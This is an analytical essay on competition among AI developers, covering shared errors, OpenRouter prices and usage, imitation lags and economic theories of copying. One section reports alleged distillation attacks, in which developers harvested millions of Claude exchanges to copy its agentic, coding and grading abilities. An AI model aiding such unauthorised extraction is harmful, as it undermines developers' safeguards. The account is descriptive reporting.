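A cause of similarity is an effect of competition only if it would be weaker without rivalry, and shared data mostly would not be. Developers train on much of the same public text, so an image or a misconception that is common on the web will probably be common in all their models. Two university laboratories with no customers would get the same result. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that changing a model's architecture may not be enough to make its errors more distinctive, as one would expect if much of the similarity comes from data.

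Data can't be the whole explanation, because the trend towards similar errors was stronger in models trained further to follow instructions. Jiang and colleagues' study suggests one way this could happen. Developers often use a program called a reward model to score answers during training. The researchers compared reward models' scores with ratings from 25 people per answer, and found that they matched less well when people considered the answers about equally good. A reward model may therefore favour one of several good answers for no strong reason, and training will make that answer more common. If developers use similar reward models, their products will favour the same answers.

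Competition only partly explains why AI developers use the same training methods. Developers can adopt a published method because it works, whatever their rivals do, just as the drug companies followed the same science. Competition is a cause if a developer gives up a different method because a rival's model is winning customers.

Models can also learn from one another's outputs. This may happen by accident, since the web now contains a great deal of AI-written text, or on purpose through distillation, which a trailing developer may use to catch up. Only distillation is clearly a competitive choice. Jiang and colleagues mention AI-written training data as a possible cause of the similarity they found, but they didn't test it. Comparing only models from different developers, as Goel and colleagues did, doesn't rule it out either, because a developer can train on a rival's outputs.

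Competition acts most directly through common targets, such as the shared scoring rule in Raman and colleagues' theory. Such targets could explain why developers all work on coding and mathematics, but they explain shared mistakes poorly, since no benchmark rewards a wrong answer. They are a more plausible cause of similar writing, because Arena voters might favor a popular tone or a familiar metaphor.

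None of these studies measures how much each cause contributes. Shared data and widely known training methods could produce much of the similarity without any rivalry, so the race may not explain all of it. Despite competition, models with similar overall capability still differ in honesty and values.

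## Usage and prices: do buyers treat AI models as interchangeable?

Two models can differ in honesty and values and still be interchangeable to a buyer who doesn't notice or care. Comparing sales at different prices is one way to test whether buyers see models as interchangeable. Suppose two models have the same benchmark scores, but one costs $1 per million tokens and the other costs $10. If buyers saw no difference, the expensive one would sell almost nothing. If it keeps selling, it may have an advantage that the benchmarks don't measure. Buyers may also distrust the company behind the cheap model, or find switching too much trouble.

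Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, mainly on data from OpenRouter, where customers can compare prices in one place and switch models with little technical work. Programming made up nearly half of OpenRouter's tokens, and its customers were mostly young software companies. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, put OpenRouter at just under 1 per cent of the market for running models. Demirer and colleagues therefore added records from Microsoft's Azure, which has more established customers, but until mid-2025 the only widely used models on Azure came from OpenAI. In 2026 Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a later version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, using only the OpenRouter data.

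### Paying more for the same score

The study measured quality with an index of eight benchmarks. At the same index score, open-weight models cost 87 per cent less than closed ones in the 2025 paper and about 90 per cent less in the journal version. Yet open-weight models handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025. Their share rose to 45 per cent in August and fell back to a quarter by December.

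Most buyers weren't choosing the cheapest model at a given score, but it is less clear what they were paying for. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may not measure some important abilities. It relies on tests such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, while a software company may care more about whether a model breaks its code an hour into a job. The researchers also suggest that buyers may value open-weight models less because of weaker brands, privacy concerns or poor customer support. Of these explanations, only the unmeasured abilities would be a difference between the models themselves.

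*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), a preliminary version of the same research, gives an example. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens and scored 60.4 per cent on a coding test, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 per cent. Claude was still the most used model in two popular coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, with Gemini second. Programmers may have liked something about Claude that the test didn't measure, or the apps may have worked better with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also only a few weeks old when the data ended, so some programmers may not have switched yet.

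### What kind of difference buyers see

No single model led in every use. In late 2025, Google had the most-used model in just over half of the 12 categories that Demirer and colleagues examined, and xAI had recently taken the lead in programming from Anthropic. Individual categories were more concentrated than the market as a whole. Programming, health and marketing were each about as concentrated as a market split equally between two or three developers.

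Vertical differentiation could produce much of this pattern, even though it looks like horizontal differentiation. The models that people used for programming had an average index score of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for translation. Translators may agree that the programmers' models are better but decide that they aren't worth the price. Evidence of horizontal differentiation would require models of similar quality to lead in different uses, and Demirer and colleagues report that they often did. However, a model can also win a category through a business deal. Partnerships with coding apps helped xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 rise quickly in programming, and it was free on Roo Code.

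When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Claude 4 Sonnet later displaced 3.7 in much the same way. Customers who move from an old Sonnet to a better one are responding to a vertical difference. Customers of other developers who don't switch when Claude improves may want something different from a model, which would be a horizontal difference. They may also be loyal to a brand or use software built around another model.

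Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok Code Fast 1 both grew quickly without an obvious drop in any rival's use. Demirer and colleagues conclude that these models expanded the market. The apparent expansion may be partly an effect of OpenRouter's fast growth, which could hide losses to a new competitor. If a model's use would have risen from 100 to 130 but the competitor limits the rise to 110, the model has lost 20 even though its use grew.

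The leading models change quickly. The ten most used models in December 2025 had about 60 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic, up from about 30 per cent in September, and none of them had been released as of February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in the year. In early December 2026, two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash held the top two places in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. This turnover suggests that buyers notice improvements and can switch easily, at least on OpenRouter. Inertia is therefore a less convincing explanation for the price premium there, although some of the turnover is just customers upgrading to the same developer's next model.

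In the Azure records, slightly more than half of firms used only one model in a given month by mid-2025, down from over three quarters two years earlier. Most firms that used several still sent more than 90 per cent of their tokens to one of them. This fits differentiation, if each firm has found the model that suits it, but it fits interchangeability equally well, since a firm has no need for a second model that does the same job. It does weaken the argument that developers should specialise because customers will combine models with different strengths. Fradkin took the mix of models used within apps as a sign of differentiation, but an app can have a varied mix even if each of its users sticks to one model.

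### Most of the tokens, little of the money

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens on the platform rose from 31 per cent in the first week of December 2025 to 78 per cent in the last full week of November 2026. Closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending. If the spending figure covers the same period as the 78 per cent figure, closed models cost about ten times as much per token as open-weight models on average.

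Customers used closed models more over the year, even though those models' share of OpenRouter's traffic fell from 69 to 22 per cent. Total weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion tokens, so use of closed models rose about fifteenfold. Much of the new traffic came from AI agents, which send earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step. In October the average agent request carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's. Customers seem to have sent most of this bulk work to cheap models and kept paying for expensive ones where they thought quality mattered, which is vertical differentiation. Token counts alone therefore greatly exaggerate how far cheap models have replaced expensive ones.

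In *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, Menlo Ventures (2026) found a similar split among larger businesses, where open-weight models had 19 per cent of use and 4 per cent of spending. Anthropic's share of business spending on model access rose from 40 to 55 per cent in a year and OpenAI's from 27 to 31 per cent, while Google's fell from 21 to 9 per cent. (Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter.) Google's best model was only nine points behind Anthropic's on Arena in March 2026, so similar ratings don't guarantee similar sales. But without prices, market shares are weak evidence that buyers see models as different, because buyers who see no difference between two products still have to pick one.

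*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) estimates more directly where customers go when a price changes, using OpenRouter data from August 2025 to February 2026. The prices of individual models hardly moved, so Lisk grouped each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value products. Open-weight and closed models looked almost like separate markets. When one product's price rose by 1 per cent, use of another product rose by about 0.13 per cent if both were open-weight or both were closed, and by less than 0.01 per cent otherwise.

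The same estimates imply that a product loses only 0.78 per cent of its use when its price rises by 1 per cent, so a developer could raise its price and earn more from fewer tokens. Perhaps developers were holding prices down to win customers, but it seems at least as likely that weekly data miss customers who take months to switch. The data also end before most of the growth in open-weight use, so the two markets may be less separate now.

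### Why falling prices don't settle the matter

The average price of a million paid tokens on OpenRouter fell from $0.88 to $0.14 between early January and late November 2026, mostly for reasons other than a price war. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a third of the fall came from caching, which gives customers a discount on text the model has already processed. Another 28 per cent came from customers moving to open-weight models, and 16 per cent from a larger share of input tokens, which cost less than output tokens. New models that launched at lower prices accounted for only about 3 per cent.

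Developers of closed models rarely change a model's price after launch. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models' prices changed in 0.9 per cent of weeks, weighted by use, compared with 10.5 per cent for open-weight models, which many companies can host and sell. Developers of closed models often release a better model at the old price instead, as Anthropic did with Claude 4 Sonnet. For buyers who value quality, this amounts to a price cut, and competition can force it as it can an ordinary price cut.

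The price of matching the original GPT-4's capability fell about a thousandfold in two years. Prices within a market tier, where the models keep improving, have fallen more slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that they halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. These declines don't show that models have become a commodity, because better training methods and hardware also make answers cheaper to produce. A developer whose costs fall by 90 per cent can cut its price by as much and keep the same percentage margin. Bertrand argued that competition removes the margin, which token prices alone don't reveal.

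### The commodity trap

Narayanan and Kapur argue in their 2026 essay *Up the Stack* that selling answers by the token won't repay the cost of building AI. They consider models "largely undifferentiated". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all stay near the frontier, their costs are similar, and hundreds of benchmarks let customers see how close their models are. Software like OpenRouter's makes it easy to switch between models. Narayanan and Kapur expect prices to fall close to marginal cost once there is enough computing power to meet demand.

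Narayanan and Kapur take their historical evidence from six industries with high building costs, including railways, telecoms and airlines. The companies that built the infrastructure usually kept little of the value it created, and airlines typically have net margins of 2 to 4 per cent. They calculate that at a similar margin of 5 per cent, AI companies would need $16–32 trillion of revenue a year to recover an investment of $4–8 trillion over five years.

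Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to become harder to replace by selling products and services built on their models, such as ChatGPT, Claude Code or agents that work like employees. A company that uses such a product for years fills it with documents, memories and customised workflows that are hard to move. Long contracts and prepaid credits make leaving more expensive, and staff may lose the habit of working without the product. Sellers of business software have kept gross margins of 75 per cent or more for decades, partly because of such switching costs. Narayanan and Kapur accept that some of these barriers are still weak in AI, citing OpenAI's unsuccessful store for customised chatbots.

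"Largely undifferentiated" is too strong a description of AI models in 2026. OpenRouter removes most of the technical difficulty of switching between models, yet its customers pay about ten times as much for tokens from closed models as for tokens from open-weight ones. A shortage of computing power could keep prices above cost even for identical models, but it doesn't explain why buyers prefer a closed model when an open-weight one with the same score is available for less. The Remote Labor Index also shows that models differ on the hardest work.

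Narayanan and Kapur are more convincing about ordinary tasks, for which they say open-weight models are often good enough. The growth of cheap tokens supports them. The price gap near the top is also narrower than the average discount suggests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that in September the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on a benchmark index and cost 60 per cent as much. Narayanan and Kapur's forecast is also about a mature industry in which models improve more slowly, so the present premium can't refute it. If buyers pay extra mainly because closed models are a few months ahead, the premium could disappear once the best models stop improving.

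### The model and the product around it

A customer who pays more for Claude might be paying for the model, the software that comes with it, or reliable service. Comparisons that hold one of these constant help separate their effects.

| What stays the same | What varies | What buyers did |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model | The company that runs it | Used a host about 1.1 per cent less when its price was 1 per cent higher |
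| A coding app | The model | Used Claude 3.7 Sonnet most, despite its higher price |
| ChatGPT | The model | Protested until OpenAI brought back GPT-4o |

The top row is the most surprising. Several companies may run exactly the same open-weight model, and if customers cared only about the model, a host that charged slightly more would lose nearly all of them. Demirer and colleagues estimate a much smaller loss. Hosts differ in reliability, data policies and speed (sometimes by a factor of more than five), though OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for some requests. Buyers respond weakly to price even when the models are identical, so a weak response doesn't prove that models differ. Some of the premium for closed models is probably for service too.

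The other two rows are evidence about models. People using the same coding app chose between Claude and Gemini, so the app's design can't explain the choice, although the app may have worked better with one of them. Narayanan and Kapur discuss the GPT-4o protest as an example of attachment to a model's tone or personality, which they count as a barrier to switching. This fits poorly with their view that models are undifferentiated, because users had the same product from the same company and still wanted one model rather than another.

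The table doesn't compare the same model across rival products. If programmers paid more to use Claude through Claude Code than through another company's tool, the difference would measure what Anthropic's product adds.

Some kinds of customer also switch models more easily than others. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) mentions a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. But *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found old versions of open-weight models still in use alongside newer ones, and suggests that customers' existing systems influence which model they choose. Subscribers to chat products may be harder to move than businesses that pay by the token. In a survey of 69 paying ChatGPT users for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), only 20 per cent said they would switch to a competitor if the price rose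 by 25 per cent, and 44 per cent said they would keep their plan. Almost everyone would leave in a commodity market. However, the sample is small and the price rise was hypothetical.

### Revenue and losses

Developers are already earning much more from products. Menlo Ventures estimates that sales of AI developers' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the coding market grew to $10 billion. ChatGPT has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue, according to Narayanan and Kapur. They predicted this shift toward products, but it doesn't show that the underlying models are alike. Buyers also pay for strong models in coding, so some of that $24 billion may be due to the model rather than the product.

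Profits are even harder to interpret. Critics of the AI boom point to developers' mounting losses, as Narayanan and Kapur note, while its supporters point to Anthropic's first profitable quarter. Losses are weak evidence that models are a commodity, because they reflect the cost of developing future models as well as answering today's users. A developer can charge far more than an answer costs to produce and still lose money. The gross margin on running models would be a much better test.

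Narayanan and Kapur cite a prediction by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that leading developers will let their token businesses decline to protect more profitable products. If that happens, prices and usage will be weaker evidence about the models. A company with years of work stored in one developer's product might keep paying for it even if every rival's model had the same strengths and weaknesses.

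## Imitation: when copying makes a distinct model unprofitable

A distinctive model earns much of its money before rivals catch up, though some customers may stay with its developer afterward. The time a rival takes to match a new feature or capability is called the imitation lag. If the lag is too short, a developer can lose money on something buyers want.

### A break-even rule

Suppose a developer spends F on a distinct capability, such as much better legal reasoning, and earns an extra profit of m a month until a rival matches it. If we ignore discounting (the preference for money now over money later), the capability pays for itself only if the rival takes longer than F/m months to match it. If the capability costs $300 million and earns an extra $50 million a month, the rival has to take more than six months.

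The rule assumes that the leader's extra profit disappears as soon as a rival catches up, as in Bertrand's price war. The table relaxes that assumption and treats the capability as useful for 24 months, until newer models replace it.

| Imitation lag | Profit if the leader keeps nothing after the match | Profit if it keeps $10 million a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −$150 million | $60 million |
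| 6 months | 0 | $180 million |
| 12 months | $300 million | $420 million |
| Never matched | $900 million | $900 million |

If rivals take three months to copy the model, the leader makes a profit instead of a loss when loyal customers let it keep a fifth of the premium. The leader also gains $40–50 million from each extra month of delay, so it has good reason to spend money on secrecy.

Cheap copying hurts the leader even when it is slow, because the rival's own costs determine whether it copies at all. Suppose the leader's capability takes $20 million a month in profit from a rival, which could win it back by matching the capability. If matching also costs $300 million, the rival needs 15 months of use to recover the money. A rival that can't catch up until month 12 has too little time left, so it won't try, and the leader makes the full $900 million. If matching costs only $30 million,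 the rival can recover the money in six weeks, so it will copy in month 12, and the leader's profit falls to $300 million.

A developer can also spend its money on copying rivals instead of building something new. If $300 million would buy either one new capability or ten that rivals already have, the new capability has to earn more than the ten copies combined, which is much harder than earning back the $300 million. Developers that choose the copies end up with broad and increasingly similar capabilities.

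### Why waiting to copy reduces variety

The option of waiting to copy a rival can reduce the number of research lines that firms pursue, although at least one firm must still invent something for others to copy. *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation* (Bessen and Maskin, 2009) shows this with a simple model of two firms. When either firm succeeds, the other can copy the invention for free, and both then earn a share of its value.

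For example, suppose an invention is worth $1,000 million and two firms would each earn half of that, whichever one makes it. One firm working alone has a 60 per cent chance of finding it. If the second firm tried a different research line, the chance that at least one succeeds would rise to 84 per cent. Society would gain $240 million on average from the second attempt, but the second firm would gain only $120 million. If the attempt costs $200 million, the second firm will wait and copy, though society would be better off if it tried.

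Leaks had the opposite effect in Gerlach and colleagues' theory, pushing firms towards different products. In that theory, a firm that learns from its rival still sells the product it set out to make, so choosing a distant position protects both firms. Copying the distinctive product itself removes this protection.

In *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu identified another reason why research has too little variety. Some research lines have little use now but will become valuable when needs change. By then, other firms will probably have improved on the early work and taken the profit. Suppose a new line will be worth $200 million in five years, and its pioneer has a 20 per cent chance of still being ahead. The pioneer expects to earn $40 million, so it will prefer a familiar line that pays $60 million today, even though later firms would build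 on its work on the new line and society would get the whole $200 million.

In Acemoglu's theory, researchers partly correct this when they disagree about what is promising or have different interests. An AI developer whose founders believe in an unfashionable architecture may pursue it even if a developer that only maximised profit would not.

### When the leader gains from imitation

Copying can also benefit the original inventor. Bessen and Maskin extend their model to a sequence of inventions, each building on the last, as the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 built on VisiCalc and Excel built on Lotus. A firm that copies the latest invention can look for the next, and if it finds one, the original inventor can copy that in turn.

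Suppose each invention is worth $100 million, ignoring research costs, and the chances of success are still 60 per cent for one firm and 84 per cent for two. A firm working alone expects to produce 1.5 inventions before the sequence stops, worth $150 million. Two firms expect to produce 5.25 between them, so each receives about $263 million if they split the value equally. The original inventor is better off with an imitator as long as the inventor keeps at least 29 per cent of their combined value.

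But if the imitator follows the same research line, and both firms succeed or fail together, the chance of success stays at 60 per cent and the inventor's half is worth only $75 million. An imitator therefore helps only if it brings different ideas. Copying must also be slow or costly enough to leave the inventor some profit, and Bessen and Maskin assume that imitators sell somewhat different products.

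The effect is probably weaker in AI. In this model, the sequence of inventions ends when nobody finds the next one, whereas AI developers have many other ways to make progress after a failure. Bessen and Maskin's historical evidence is only suggestive. After American courts strengthened software patents in the 1980s and 1990s, the firms that obtained most of these patents spent less on research relative to sales, but other changes in the industry could have caused this.

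*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) examines how imitation affects the pace of progress. Two firms compete in each industry, and a laggard has to draw level before it can overtake. Easier imitation shortens the time a leader stays ahead, which discourages research. But it also makes firms level more often, and level firms do the most research because each wants to escape competition with the other.

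The table applies the simplest version of their equations to an invented industry. A leader earns $1 billion a year and does no research until its rival draws level. Level firms earn a third of a billion each, and a laggard earns nothing. (The interest rate is 5 per cent, and research that produces x advances a year on average costs x²/2 billion dollars.)

| Average time for imitation alone to close a gap | Share of time the firms are level | Frontier advances per year |
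|---|---|---|
| Never | 22% | 0.50 |
| 1 year | 55% | 0.57 |
| 6 months | 78% | 0.47 |
| 3 months | 93% | 0.30 |
| 1 month | 99% | 0.11 |

Slow imitation speeds up progress slightly, and fast imitation nearly stops it. Aghion and colleagues also find that progress rises and then falls as imitation gets faster, for most degrees of competition. The main exception is when buyers see the two products as almost perfect substitutes. Even a little imitation then usually slows progress. The copying delay that gives the fastest progress depends on the table's invented profits and costs, so the table can't show whether AI developers copy one another too quickly.

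AI developers match each other within months, yet the frontier has kept moving fast. This suggests that developers expect a worthwhile reward for being ahead, or that investors are paying for research that current profits wouldn't justify. Because the theory measures firms on a single scale, it explains how imitation produces crowding but can't show whether rivals' capability profiles become more alike.

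Leaders can respond to imitation by keeping their innovations secret. Aghion and colleagues extend their model to a case where laggards learn only from what the leader sells. They find that the leader may hold back its newest innovation, but never when that innovation puts it only one step ahead of its rival. By the same reasoning, a leading AI developer with close competitors would release its best model.

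### Copying to keep up and copying to learn

*Why Do Firms Imitate Each Other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) divides theories of imitation into two groups. In one, a firm copies a rival to avoid falling behind. In the other, it copies because it thinks the rival has better information.

A developer's motive for copying affects which differences survive. A developer that wants to keep up will match a feature even if it doubts that customers value it, because adding an unwanted feature would hurt it less than lacking one that customers want and a rival has. Firms with similar resources have the most reason to copy each other for this purpose. A developer that copies to learn will follow whichever firm seems to know most, even one much larger or smaller, and should stop when that firm's product fails. But if the firm it follows is wrong, the whole industry can make the same mistake.

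*Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?* tested both explanations on product launches in Japan's soft-drink industry and found some support for each. Japanese firms often launched similar drinks at about the same time and ended up with matching product lines, which happened much less among American firms. Soft drinks were equally easy to copy in both countries, so ease of copying doesn't fully determine how similar firms become.

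### How quickly AI developers match one another

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, a little over four months later, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8 per cent on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2 per cent for the full version of o1, which came out in December 2024. If its lead in reasoning had earned OpenAI an extra $50 million a month until R1 appeared, and nothing afterwards, the extra revenue would have totalled about $210 million.

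The interval doesn't show whether DeepSeek copied o1 or, if it did, how long that took. DeepSeek had described the reinforcement-learning method behind R1 in a February 2024 paper on mathematics, seven months before OpenAI released its preview of o1. Both developers may have been pursuing the same opportunity.

In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that DeepSeek has extracted reasoning capabilities from American models since at least 2024 to train R1 and another model, V3. DeepSeek's researchers had already denied part of this when *Nature* published their paper on R1 in September 2025. They told the journal's reviewers that R1 hadn't learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but accepted that its training data from the web might include AI-written text. Independent work and copying could both have contributed to R1, and release dates can't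 show how much each did.

Product features are easier to date. In December 2024, Google launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web for several minutes and writes a report with references. Other developers soon released their own versions. The last column shows how much development cost Google could have recovered by each date, assuming it earned $50 million a month from being the only developer with the feature.

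| Developer | Release of its research agent | Days after Google | Cost recovered by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 11 December 2024 | | |
| OpenAI | 2 February 2025 | 53 | $87 million |
| xAI | 17 February 2025 | 68 | $112 million |
| Anthropic | 15 April 2025 | 125 | $206 million |

OpenAI gave its product the same name as Google's, but it had probably begun work before Google's launch, since 53 days is little time to build and test such an agent. Google's lead was short, and the effect on its profits was the same whether OpenAI copied the idea or had it independently.

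OpenAI at first included Deep Research only in a $200-a-month plan, while Google's version came with a plan that cost about $20. By March 2025, Google was letting people try its version for free. A feature list would show complete convergence by April, but customers could still see differences in quality and price.

These lags are short compared with those in some earlier industries. Bessen and Maskin cite an estimate that Japanese semiconductor firms took just over a year to bring out copies of new devices in the 1960s. At $50 million a month, a developer with a year's lead would recover $600 million. But a larger market can compensate for a shorter lag. Menlo Ventures estimates $24 billion a year for developers' own coding agents, or $2 billion a month. If a lead in coding brought in extra profit equal to 5 per cent of that, a developer could recover $400 million in four months.

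Published methods and departing staff can shorten the lag. Google researchers described the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in June 2017. A year later, OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used the transformer. OpenAI didn't have to find the architecture itself, so it could focus on how to use it. Both companies were now following the same line of research, but they initially built different kinds of model. OpenAI's model generated text, while BERT, which Google released in October 2018, was better suited to analysing existing text.

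Meta's recovery suggests that hiring from rivals may help a developer catch up. In mid-2025 Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, had helped create ChatGPT and became chief scientist of Meta's new laboratory in July. Less than nine months later, the laboratory released Muse Spark, which brought Meta back to within months of the frontier. Meta had also spent heavily on computing power, so hiring doesn't fully explain the recovery. But the new researchers already knew which approaches had worked elsewhere and, perhaps more usefully, which had failed.

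### Learning from a rival's answers

A developer can also learn from a rival's model by training its own model on the rival model's answers. This technique is called distillation, and developers routinely use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. By training on a strong model's answers, a weaker model learns how to solve problems that it would otherwise have to work out by trial and error.

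DeepSeek showed how effective this can be with its own models in January 2025. It trained an open-weight Qwen model on only about 800,000 examples from R1, and it scored 72.6 per cent on the mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained a same-sized Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, it scored 47 per cent.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and Claude's answer.

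| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and use of tools, coding, data analysis, control of a computer, and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and the use and coordination of tools |

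Anthropic says that all three campaigns targeted Claude's most distinctive capabilities: agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. If so, distillation helped weaker developers catch up specifically in the skills that set Claude apart, which would make their capability profiles more like Claude's. Competitors may therefore catch up soonest in a developer's greatest strengths, because those strengths attract the most copying.

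The requests for grading could also make models more alike, because a model trained with Claude's grades as its reward will learn to give the kinds of answers Claude grades highly. Shared graders may be one reason rival models give similar answers to open-ended requests. Anthropic suspects that DeepSeek wanted the replies to its political requests so it could train its models to steer away from topics that China censors. If so, DeepSeek used a rival's model to make its own behave differently.

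When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. Collecting the answers no longer added much to the imitation lag, but the lag was still much longer than a day because MiniMax had to train a model on the answers and release it.

The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the three developers learned, which also depends on how useful the answers were and how many the developers used in training. Judging by DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have been more than enough to transfer a skill, while the 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek might have made only a modest difference. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it sells the model and uses the findings to argue for stricter export controls on chips.

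Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reports that the three developers did not reply and that many commentators had little sympathy for Anthropic, which had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of pirated books. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that China's government responded to the wider dispute by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

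The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, about nine times the total for the three developers in February. The American agencies describe distillation as the core of Chinese developers' strategy and say that it makes development significantly faster and cheaper. However, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that none of these disclosures measures how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector as a whole.

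The agencies also say that the Chinese developers try to take the best capabilities of each American model. If a developer copied one model's strength in coding and another's in writing, its own model would be good at both. That model would have a different profile from either original, but if several developers copied the same two models, their models would all have much the same profile.

### What is harder to copy

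Distillation works on skills that show in a model's answers. Other advantages depend on things that a rival can't collect by asking questions.

Computing power is one barrier to copying. A developer that learns how to build an agent that works for days still needs enough chips to run it for thousands of customers. Anthropic argues that even large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. But computing power gives little protection against other rich developers, so it separates the leaders from smaller firms more than from one another. It also tends to raise a model's overall capability more than it changes the model's relative strengths.

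Private data are more likely to preserve distinct profiles. A developer whose customers include many programmers sees which suggestions they accept and where its agent goes wrong. A rival can collect the agent's answers but not the customers' reactions. If the developer uses those reactions to improve the agent's coding, it attracts more programmers, who supply more data. A chatbot that many people use for conversation would get better at it in the same way. This could help explain why developers keep some of their relative strengths for years. But those strengths have been shrinking on Arena, so private data may not be a large advantage, or rivals may be able to pay experts to produce a substitute.

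A developer can also benefit from what its customers learn about its model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that builds an application on one developer's model and can later switch to a newcomer's. While using the first model, the company's staff learn where it fails and how to adapt it. If adapting that model to the next version of the application would cost $2 million, and adapting the newcomer's would cost $5 million, the newcomer's model has to be worth $3 million more to the company, so copying the first model's abilities would not be enough to win the customer.

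The first developer can add to this advantage or weaken it. By publishing tools and technical information, it makes its model easier to adapt, so customers use it more and learn more about it. But some of what it publishes also makes a rival's model easier to adopt. Xu and colleagues find that its best strategy depends on how much customers learn from experience:

| How much customers learn | The developer's best strategy | What the customer does later |
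|---|---|---|
| Little | High fee, full openness | Switches to the newcomer |
| More | High fee, restricted openness | Stays |
| A great deal | Low fee, greater but still partial openness | Stays |

The developer gives up some profit at first when customers learn a great deal, because they will be hard to win away later. If they learn little, it is better off earning what it can before they leave. The theory holds the quality of the first model fixed, so it can't show how large a rival's technical lead must be to overcome customers' experience. It does explain why a developer might invest in a capability with a short imitation lag, since the capability attracts customers. In the break-even rule, their experience increases what the developer keeps after rivals match the capability.

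### Would advanced AI erase the differences?

Some people on AI forums argue that the differences between developers' models will not last. They expect that once AI can do AI research, each developer's system will keep improving its own software. Because developers use similar chips and train on similar data, their systems will eventually arrive at equally good methods, whatever they started with. Developers will then sell the same general intelligence, and competition will drive the price down to the cost of running it.

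The argument is plausible for training methods. Good methods are general and already spread quickly, and a capable AI researcher could rediscover a rival's method without seeing it. But the argument assumes that developers will have enough time and computing power to reach a point where their software stops improving much. Until then, a small lag could matter more than it does now. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a developer four months behind trails by about 5 points. If research became five times faster and the lag stayed at four months, the developer would trail by about 23 points. The gap would stay at about 5 points only if imitation sped up as much as research did.

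AI that shortens the imitation lag will probably also lower the cost of inventing something new. If the $300 million capability cost only $30 million to develop and still earned $50 million a month, it would pay for itself in 18 days. The developer would then have a reason to build the next capability even if rivals matched each one within a month. Copying would make distinct models unprofitable only if the lag fell faster than the cost of innovation, and the argument includes no reason to expect that.

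The assumption of equal hardware is also doubtful. Google designs its own AI chips, and American export controls limit what Chinese developers can buy. Even developers with the same kind of chip may own very different numbers. If AI systems do the research, a developer with more chips can run more of them, so it could get further ahead as long as there were improvements left to find.

Supporters of the argument accept that developers would keep their private data, but say that any profit would then come from the data rather than from general intelligence. They may be right about the source of the profit, but their position implies that the products would still differ. A model trained on millions of programmers' corrections might be better for programmers than an equally intelligent rival.

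The argument is stronger for customer ties. If an AI agent could move a company's documents, instructions and software to a rival overnight, switching would be much easier. Xu and colleagues find that a developer has more trouble keeping customers when their experience carries over to other models. Advanced AI could therefore weaken the customer ties that now protect a developer after rivals have matched its capabilities.

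Developers could also make equally intelligent models that behave differently. The models might differ in which requests they refuse, how readily they act without asking, and what they do when a customer's instructions conflict with someone else's interests. As AI improves, developers should find it easier to give a model the character they want. These differences could last even if rivals knew exactly how to copy them, because the rivals might not want to.

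## What developers choose: research programmes, customers and safety policies

If developers don't want to copy one another, their research should differ. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the leading developers keep most of their plans private. Published papers are the best public record, but they leave out what companies prefer to keep secret.

### What companies and universities publish

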